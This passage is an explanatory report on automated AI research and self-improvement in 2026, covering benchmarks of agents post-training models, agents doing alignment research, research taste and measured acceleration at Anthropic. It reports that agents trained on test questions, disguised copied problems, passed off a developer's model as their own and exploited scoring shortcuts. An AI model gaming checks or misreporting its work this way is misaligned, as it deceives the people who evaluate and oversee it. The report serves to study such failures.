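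The cost of checking is a more practical limit, and the logic of Amdahl's law applies to it. When checking a candidate costs 99 times as much as generating it, making generation free lets a budget cover only 1% more candidates. *NOVA* (2026) likewise concludes that the capacity to check determines the pace of AI discovery in general when checking costs much more than generating.

Researchers have begun to measure the resources that evaluation takes, mostly in agents that revise their own software while their weights stay fixed. *Hyperagents* (2026) estimates that 100 rounds of revision used 33 million tokens (the units of text that models process) to make changes and 50.6 million, about 60% of the total, to evaluate them. In one run described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), working out the improvements took about 0.03% of the computing, and evaluation took most of the time. The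 paper recommends running free automatic checks first and leaving resource-intensive tests until last.

These percentages depend on what counts as checking. *The RSI Tax* (2026) separates verification from writing the revisions and from exploration, which includes extra attempts at a task to get ideas for improvements. Counting those attempts as checking would increase checking's share.

Improvement also takes more work as a loop goes on. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a system has to repeat generation and evaluation in every round, while the gains usually shrink. Near the limit of a model's ability, the system also has to discard most of the model's attempts. In Dineen and colleagues' ordinary R-Zero run, by the last round only about one problem in 50 was both useful and correctly answered.

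### Which claims hold up

Models can improve each other without an outside check, but only to a limited extent. They can gain several points on a benchmark, probably in large part by making better use of what they already know. There is little evidence so far that such a loop can keep making itself more capable. The strongest evidence comes from J-Zero, but it improved for only ten rounds and started with a judge trained elsewhere. The R-Zero and J-Zero experiments used models with at most eight billion weights. R-Zero's 4B model kept improving for longer than the smaller ones, so loops built from much larger models may also take longer to stall.

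With a reliable outside check, models can learn from problems that no person has written or solved, and the check will reject a wrong answer even if the models agree on it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* ranks checks by reliability, with proof checkers at the top and learned judges below them. It finds that the strongest examples of self-improvement tend to use the most reliable checks, but these checks cover the fewest tasks. Models therefore have the most potential to keep improving each other in mathematics and programming. In laboratory science, the outside check is usually an experiment, so models that depend on it can learn only as fast as the results come in.

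## Can AI agents train other models as well as people can?

In self-play, models generate their own practice, but people still design the training. An agent that could also design the training would take over far more of AI research. In 2026 several groups tested whether agents could do this. They gave agents a model with little or no post-training, a way to score it and limited computing power, then compared the results with what people had achieved. Agents can now beat people at raising a single score, but the models they train don't yet match the all-round models that companies produce. There is much weaker evidence that agents can tell which research is worth doing.

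### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a base model, one benchmark on which to raise the model's score, a single high-end chip, internet access and ten hours. It supplies no starter code or training data, and the agent chooses its own method. The test uses four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion weights (two from the Qwen3 family, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3) and seven benchmarks, so a full evaluation takes 28 runs. Agents may not train on the test questions, alter the scoring software or start from a different model. A language model checks each run for cheating, and a run that breaks the rules gets only the base model's score.

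Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent in the first results, from March 2026. The models it trained averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the versions their developers had post-trained.

The 23.2% overstates what the training achieved. Base models often fail these tests because they give answers in the wrong format, and a few worked examples in the prompt raised their average to 18.1% without any training. Opus 4.6's lead over that figure comes entirely from function calling, in which a model must call software with exactly the right inputs. On the other six benchmarks taken together, the models it trained did slightly worse than base models given examples.

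Function calling also produced the clearest wins over human engineers. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89%, while Google's own version scored 67%. Google used far more computing power, but it was building a general assistant, while the agent had to teach only one skill.

Almost every agent relied on supervised fine-tuning and spent its time adjusting the data and settings. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage. Many agents stopped hours before the deadline. Rank and colleagues expect agents can reach about 30% just by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. Reaching 50% probably requires reinforcement learning, distillation from stronger models or new methods.

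The top-scoring agent also broke the rules most often, with 12 violations in 84 runs. In one case Opus 4.6 copied programming problems from the test and renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. MiniMax M2.5 trained on a complete set of science test questions, repeated ten times. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished model as its own. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that the rules prohibited using OpenAI's service to generate training data, but used it for that several hours later, probably because the rule had dropped out of the text it could still see. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6%, and the checks found no violations in any of its runs.

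### Closing the gap

Newer models have done much better on PostTrainBench, and several groups have tried to improve the agents in other ways.

*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) turns the working habits of experienced engineers into instructions and tools for the agent. The agent has to check its data, try a small training run before a large one, examine failures and keep a log. This raised GPT-5.4's score from 23.2% to 26.9%, and raised the score of a weaker model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 12.1% to 19.6%. The parts seem to depend on one another. In tests on one base model, the agent scored 32.6% with the full set, 26.7% with no guidance, and 20.2% when only the part about training runs was removed.

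In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to put the same skill into a model's weights. They turned published research into 281 practice tasks, had leading models attempt them, and trained a smaller open model to imitate 324 good sessions from those attempts. The smaller model's score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, about level with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 under the same conditions. Here models taught another model how to train models, an unusual form of mutual training. But because the smaller model learned by imitation, it may not get far beyond its teachers.

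The best result so far is 39.0%, scored by the TrainExplorer system with GLM-5.2 as its model. The same model scored 31.7% in Claude Code, a standard coding harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.2% in a standard harness. According to *TrainExplorer* (2026), agents tend to choose a familiar training method and stick with it. They also change several things at once, so they can't tell which change helped. To avoid these problems, TrainExplorer first picks possible methods from a library of more than 300 papers, then changes one component at a time.

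| Benchmark | Base models | Base models with examples | Opus 4.6 (March) | TrainExplorer (November) | Developers' versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| School maths | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Science questions | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| Programming | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
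| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

In March the best agent closed 36% of the gap between the base models and the developers' versions. By November the best agent closed 72%. Small differences between papers mean little, because the groups used different hardware and settings. For example, GPT-5.4 without extra guidance scored 20.2% in Rank and colleagues' tests and 23.2% in Yu and colleagues'. But a doubling in eight months is too large to be explained by hardware and settings.

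Even an agent that matched the developers' scores would not have done everything they did, because it trains a separate model for each benchmark, while a developer's single model has to handle all seven and many other tasks. The developers' versions also date from 2025 and stay fixed as agents improve.

### A weak model teaching a strong one

Other tests come from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. One of its problems is how people could supervise a system more capable than they are. Researchers study this by having a weak model, which stands in for people, teach a stronger one. They measure success by the "performance gap recovered":

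(achieved − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

Here "weak" is the weak model's score, "achieved" is the strong model's score after learning from it, and "ceiling" is what the strong model scores after training on correct answers. If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model reaches 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the strong model has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 0.75 of the gap.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) compares people with nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 on this problem. Two researchers spent seven days refining four of the most promising published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents ran their own experiments, shared findings on a forum and could have any idea scored. After another five days, they had recovered 0.97. In the example above, recovering 0.23 would mean reaching 64.6%, and recovering 0.97 would mean reaching 79.4%. The agents' work cost about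 $18,000, or $22 for each of their 800 hours.

The result shows that a company can buy this kind of progress cheaply, but not that the agents had better ideas than the two researchers, because the agents put in far more hours. Anthropic chose the problem because it has a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack.

The best method also worked on tasks the agents hadn't practised on, recovering 0.94 of the gap in maths and 0.47 in coding. The second-best method recovered 0.75 in maths but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. This was a single trial with a simple scoring method, but Anthropic also says agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

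Some agents used exploits that had nothing to do with the problem. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths question was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. (R-Zero also uses the most common answer as its training label, so some of its labels are wrong.) Another agent ran the code it was supposed to assess and read off the result. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries.

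The agents did best when each began with a different, vague suggestion. Without these suggestions they soon settled on similar ideas, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had. A prescribed workflow made them perform much worse. But Yu and colleagues' workflows helped, perhaps because they covered the engineering and left the agent to decide what to try.

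### Agents against 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) is a larger study that compared how well agents and people could reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Chen and colleagues assigned five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to each problem. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour, saw the model's scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the small model significantly worse at general tasks.

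The best methods closed much of the gap to a perfect score on some problems and less on others, ranging from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). On all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw. Using several benchmarks mattered because methods that agents had tuned on only one did not carry over to others.

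For comparison, 28 researchers worked on seven of the problems. They had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one problem. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both raised the score and passed the check on general ability.

This comparison heavily favours the agents. The researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts on each problem, so luck would have raised it somewhat. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They suggest that people should choose the benchmarks, agents should search for methods, and people should then refine the best ones.

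Another of their experiments gives better evidence of how much human ideas help. They started 30 new runs from the researchers' proposals and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so an agent that can make 150 attempts may not need a good first idea.

Cheating was rarer than on PostTrainBench, occurring in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In about two-thirds of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance.

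Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 could change only the training data. In about 60 hours, using about 2,400 examples, it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit of the ten problems. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. This is the closest any of the experiments comes to one generation of models training the next. But the early version had already received some alignment training, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that measured its success, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning.

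The study's final title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), is more modest because it leaves out "reliably" and covers only failures that researchers already know how to measure.

### Which research is worth doing?

In all these experiments, people had chosen the problem and the agents received a score for their results. Deciding what to work on is a different skill, which researchers call taste. Anthropic suggests that agents might make up for poor taste by trying a huge number of ideas. That works when each attempt takes few resources and there is a reliable way to pick out the best one.

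*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed clearly and the researchers felt confident. The paper estimates that another researcher would prefer the higher-scoring proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

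With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the ranking of models means little. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still did surprisingly badly, since both were among the best models on general tests of agents' abilities. One reader of *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and the models did little reasoning and couldn't search the web.

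A deeper problem is that nobody carried out the proposals, so the experts' preferences serve as the right answers. But the experts' estimated agreement before the discussions was only 53%, so a model that disagrees with them could have poor judgment or could be right.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models research published up to 2025 and compared their more than 90,000 proposals with papers from 2026. The models could find the topics and general methods that researchers took up, but they rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals below the human papers, especially on their chances of success. They gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared, which suggests that the models hadn't simply spotted opportunities that people missed. An earlier test, *TastyBench*, found that models were also bad at predicting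 which papers would gather citations fastest, though its makers suspect that citations are a poor measure of a project's value.

Poor judgement matters most where mistakes are hard to detect. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive them. When a question has no reliable test, agents can make mistakes that human reviewers also miss, and those mistakes end up in the overall safety assessment. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at the organisation Arcadia Impact that illustrate how this could happen. Each run produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled code changes, and researchers who looked through them often formed wrong impressions. Agents also raised their scores in ways that missed the point of the task.

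### Choosing the next experiment

The best evidence that agents can have good taste comes from a test in which people and models get the same feedback. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) sets eight AI research problems, such as choosing data for pre-training. The person or model chooses the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, does the programming. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one chip.

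Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by how little computing someone needs to reach a given score. If the best expert needs 20 hours of computing and a model needs 10, the model has a multiplier of 2. They recruited 24 experts, with at least two for each problem, and used the best expert attempt on each as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about one-thirtieth of the cost. The model probably does have a lead, but its size is very uncertain because the study used only eight problems.

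This rules out the simple explanation that agents can carry out research but can't exercise judgement. It also fits Anthropic's finding that models are getting better at suggesting a researcher's next step. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves and designed them to give quick, easily checked results. An agent working on TasteVal can correct a bad choice within hours, while a model judging a proposal in TASTE never learns how the research would have turned out.

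On TasteVal, the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts', regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months. Models are quickly getting faster at reaching a given result, but their best results are improving much more slowly. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into a well-known forecasting model, the estimated chance that better taste alone could drive a runaway acceleration rose from 51% to 88%. They call this substitution naive, and it assumes that the multiplier applies to research at leading companies.

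That research includes experiments far larger than any in these tests. An agent can run 150 half-hour attempts in 75 hours of computing. If each attempt took a week, running 150 one after another would take almost three years, so the agent could no longer make up for poor choices by making so many attempts.

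## How much faster has AI research become?

Only a handful of companies run experiments that large, and they keep most of their results private. In 2026, though, Anthropic let outside investigators study its internal data, and both Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how their researchers use AI. The investigators concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The companies' own figures are more dramatic, but they are weaker evidence of progress.

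### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents the investigators' findings. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

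The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

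The main estimate means that Anthropic made about two years of progress in one. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the 1.4 less informative.

The result also depends on how one draws the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the public models alone could show a single jump and no lasting change in speed, with the jump coming when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of larger models. The scores of unreleased models make that reading hard to believe. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep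 as before also fits quite well. If the jump came mostly from the size of the models, research has sped up by less than the 1.9 figure suggests.

Larger training runs usually produce more capable models, but growth in computing power can explain faster progress only if that growth has itself sped up. Suppose training runs used to grow threefold a year and this supplied half of all progress. To double the total rate of progress while better methods contributed the same amount as before, computing power would have to contribute three times as much, which means training runs would have to grow 27-fold a year. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data on training, "confidently" ruled out this explanation. Outsiders can't repeat the check without the same data.

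METR was much less sure how much of the speed-up AI had caused. It guesses about 80%, but EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence and that Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. METR also thinks factors other than AI contributed to the gains in late 2025, when the faster trend began.

A change in training methods may explain the acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's discussion thread that began in 2024, points out that progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed that year, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's progress showed no such change in 2024 but sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale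 reasoning training a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

This is a serious alternative, and the public data can't yet rule it out, but the two explanations predict different outcomes. After OpenAI sped up, its progress stayed roughly steady at the new rate. Anthropic's progress should also stay steady at its new rate if it is only catching up, but should keep accelerating if better models keep making research faster.

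METR may have seen evidence that favours one explanation, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included estimates of progress in training methods and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have shown which explanation is right.

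Anthropic's estimates had been close to METR's. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra describes as progress, plausibly because of AI, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks the models may already have crossed the company's early warning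 threshold.

AECI covers well-specified tasks, which a program or a model can grade. Anthropic's models score near the maximum on more and more of these benchmarks, and they may have become better at benchmarks than at other work. So METR's estimate is reasonable evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster than before on such tasks, but weak evidence about less clearly defined work.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic count

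In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI calculates the figure of 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday by counting every eight hours that agents spend running as one workday. That amounts to 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, with many agents running at once, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. As recently as May, the agents' total was smaller than the people's.

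The median researcher at OpenAI now uses more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest tenth of users each use more than $7,000 worth a day. Among researchers who run experiments, the number of experiments per person reached a record in August 2026, in data going back to January 2025. OpenAI cautions that its computing power also grew a lot over this period, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

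None of these figures measures progress. Running time and spending measure the resources used, and an agent that struggles with a problem for six hours adds more to both than one that solves it in an hour. Extra experiments may produce discoveries or may just test worse ideas. OpenAI makes a similar point and expects the overall pace of research to increase less than these figures.

Some of OpenAI's other evidence is more relevant. Researchers ask for technical help less often in one of the main internal channels, and one support team has stopped holding office hours. Agents also succeed more often at the tasks researchers give them. But in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human still had to intervene at least once, and high-level planning makes up very little of what agents write.

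Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its software, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was by then adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The amount per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024, so AI is very probably the reason for the increase, but Anthropic says that eightfold is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

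Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. Estimates of this kind depend heavily on their assumptions. Suppose code and all other work matter equally, so that output is the square root of their product. Eight times as much code, with the other work unchanged, then multiplies output by 2.8. If half of the new code is padding, output only doubles. If there is no padding but code has a weight of only a quarter, output is multiplied by 1.7.

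Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic wouldn't have spent four years of an engineer's time on those errors, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's work on its most important projects.

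In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. Even the lower numbers may be too high, because people find it hard to judge how much a tool helps them. METR (2026) also reviewed an early-2026 survey of Anthropic staff and said the results provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

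Anthropic's later poll of 130 research staff produced the fourfold estimate that Cunningham and colleagues used. Ryan Greenblatt questions this estimate in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Taken literally, it means that AI helps the company as much as if every technical employee did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, which Greenblatt thought very unlikely. By October some staff gave estimates as high as twelvefold in informal Slack polls, but METR gave these little weight because people had answered without much thought.

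Experiments avoid the problem of self-reporting. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with a single task that suits AI well, and it compared only the two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with having no AI.

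AI can speed up a task like this far more than it speeds up research as a whole. Anthropic tests each new Claude model on a similar task, speeding up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But METR estimates that Anthropic's overall progress has only about doubled in speed, so other parts of the work must be holding it back.

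### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers find out whether an idea works by training models with it. Testing a new way of filtering data, for instance, might take one training run with the filter and one without, then more runs with larger models to check that the benefit remains. Agents can write the code for these runs in an afternoon, but the runs also need chips, and every company has a limited number. OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" that may become more important as agents remove other obstacles.

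An episode at OpenAI shows how high the demand for chips is. In August the company restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems. Over the following week, computing power for models of Astra's class fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. But researchers quickly found other uses for the chips, and work on other models offset about 85% of the drop.

Whitfill and Wu used data on four leading companies to estimate how well extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips. Their results were inconclusive because two versions of their model gave opposite answers. Labour seemed to be a good substitute for computing power when they counted a company's total computing power for research. But when they allowed for the growing size of the largest models, more labour was of little use without more computing power.

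The second version matters because useful experiments may have to grow along with the models. A company that gets ten times as many chips can run ten times as many tests if small tests are reliable enough, but no more than before if its tests also have to be ten times as large. Forethought thinks better methods could ease the shortage. A method that halves the computing power needed for a training run lets the same chips run twice as many experiments, but that saving disappears if researchers have to test their next ideas on models twice as large.

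Later estimates mostly assume a relationship between labour and computing power. Cotra gives the two equal weight. Greenblatt's model makes software progress proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 times computing power to the power of 0.45. Under that formula, a true fourfold increase in labour alone would make software progress 2.1 times as fast, and a tenfold increase would make it 3.5 times as fast. Neither model limits how much extra labour can speed up progress, because both set the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power at 1.

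METR's result allows a rough test of whether the true elasticity is much lower. In Cotra's calculation, progress from better methods has to rise from one unit to three. If AI accounts for 80% of the two extra units, it has made research on methods 2.6 times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.5, AI could at most double the speed of that research unless researchers also got more computing power for experiments. So either the elasticity is higher than 0.5, or Anthropic has been giving its researchers many more chips. But if the overall speed-up is only 1.4, the same calculation makes research on methods 1.64 times as fast, which is compatible with an elasticity of 0.5.

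Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks Anthropic has probably given its researchers more chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but experiments also need computing power. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, a company has a strong incentive to give them more chips for those tests. Suppose AI triples the effective amount of labour and the company triples the computing power for experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, software progress would become three times as fast, compared with 1.8 times if only labour had tripled. Tadepalli concludes that AI's direct share of the acceleration is below 50%, and that limits on research computing would therefore be a more effective way to slow AI development.

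Whether the extra chips count as a separate cause depends on the question. If Anthropic bought them because of AI, AI set off the whole acceleration. But the distinction matters for predicting future progress, because the company can't keep tripling its chips as easily as it can run more copies of a model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers report how they allocate computing power, and gives a snapshot of the company's own allocation. However, partway through METR's investigation, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

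*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against the idea that a chip shortage will soon stop the speed-up, although readers can't see the analysis behind the finding.

### Forecasts and what has happened since

In August 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a small survey of eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records at predicting world events. They asked participants how likely AI was to progress three times as fast for two years before 2029 as it did on average from 2018 to 2024. They measured progress by "effective compute", which counts both larger training runs and better methods. Doubling both the computing power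 used to train a model and the efficiency of the methods quadruples effective compute.

The experts gave a threefold acceleration a median chance of 20%, and the superforecasters gave it 8%. When asked to assume that AI could outdo human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, both groups still thought it unlikely, but they nearly agreed, with medians of 20.5% and 18%. So most of the disagreement was about whether AI would become that capable in time.

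Other forecasts concern different measures. Jack Clark of Anthropic, for example, predicts when AI could build its own successor with no human involvement. In *Import AI 455* (2026), he calls this a "reluctant view" because the implications are so large.

| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Experts and superforecasters in METR's pilot | 20% and 8% chance of a threefold acceleration lasting two years before 2029 | Roughly twofold at Anthropic over one year, on a different measure |
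| Autumn 2025 | OpenAI | An automated "research intern" by September 2026 | OpenAI reached this goal on time |
| Before METR's November report | Greenblatt, as quoted by Mowshowitz | AI speeds up progress 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 | METR estimates about twofold, mostly because of AI |
| Spring 2026 | Respondents to METR's survey | AI raises the value of their work 2.5 times by March 2027, up from 2 times in March 2026 | Not yet due |
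| May 2026 | Clark | At least a 60% chance of AI research without people by the end of 2028 | AI can't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training by itself |

Greenblatt's forecast of 1.3 now looks too low, although it is still within the range that wouldn't surprise METR. The pilot's forecasts are harder to judge. For progress to average three times the old rate over a two-year period ending before 2029, that period must begin by January 2027. A twofold speed-up at one company isn't enough, so reaching that average would require considerably more acceleration soon. But the survey compared progress with an earlier period and used a different measure, so its forecasts can't be checked directly against METR's graph.

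Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data on the share of its research done by AI. If the trend continues, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they had seen "signs of life", early indications that AI could soon make major contributions to training without human help.

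## Do AI hypotheses hold up in the laboratory?

An AI agent can often test an idea about training models within hours. An idea about a disease needs laboratory tests on cells, then perhaps tests on animals and patients. In May 2026 *Nature* published laboratory tests of ideas from two AI systems, Co-Scientist, from Google, and Robin, from the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse. Several of the drugs the systems suggested worked on cells. It is much harder to say whether the systems choose drugs better than scientists do, because the tests were small and people decided which suggestions to try.

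### How Co-Scientist ranks its ideas

A scientist starts Co-Scientist by describing a research goal in ordinary language. A group of agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.0 in the published tests, then repeats four steps:

1. **Generate.** One agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate between experts.
2. **Review.** Another agent throws out hypotheses that are plainly flawed or already known. It looks up papers relevant to the rest and checks their assumptions one by one.
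3. **Rank.** A judging agent compares hypotheses in pairs. If both are near the top, it simulates a debate of several turns before choosing a winner. Weaker hypotheses get a single quick comparison.
4. **Rework.** An agent combines, simplifies or extends the leading hypotheses, and the new versions join the tournament.

The ranking uses Elo ratings, and every new hypothesis starts at 1,200. The difference between two ratings gives the expected result of a match. For hypotheses A and B with ratings *R*ᴬ and *R*ᴮ, the chance that A wins is

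*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᴮ − *R*ᴬ)/400)).

If A has 1,400 points and B has 1,200, the exponent is −0.5 and *E* is about 0.76, so A should win about 76% of the time. After the match, A's rating changes by a constant times the difference between the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and *E*. With a constant of 32, A gains about 8 points for an expected win or loses about 24 for an unexpected loss. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

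This calculation uses no experimental results. A rating of 1,400 means the judging agent tends to prefer this hypothesis to others in the same pool, and a false hypothesis with a persuasive rationale can reach 1,400 as easily as a true one. The agent's preferences may also differ from a scientist's. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that, compared with expert reviewers, language models reviewing papers focus too much on technical soundness and too little on novelty.

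Gottweis and colleagues ran Co-Scientist on 203 research goals and found that the system's own judge rated later hypotheses higher than earlier ones, with no sign of levelling off. On 15 difficult biomedical goals, the same judge also ended up rating Co-Scientist's hypotheses higher than the best guesses of the experts who had set the goals.

Human experts favored Co-Scientist less clearly. On 11 of the goals, they ranked its output against that of three ordinary models, and it came first overall with an average rank of 2.36. Random ranking would give each system an expected average of 2.5, and with only 11 goals, a system no better than its rivals would average 2.36 or better about 40% of the time. So the experts' preferences are compatible with the ratings but barely support them.

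### Leukaemia and liver scarring

The laboratory tests are better evidence, because cells respond the same way however persuasive a hypothesis is. Most of these tests involved drug repurposing, or finding new uses for existing drugs.

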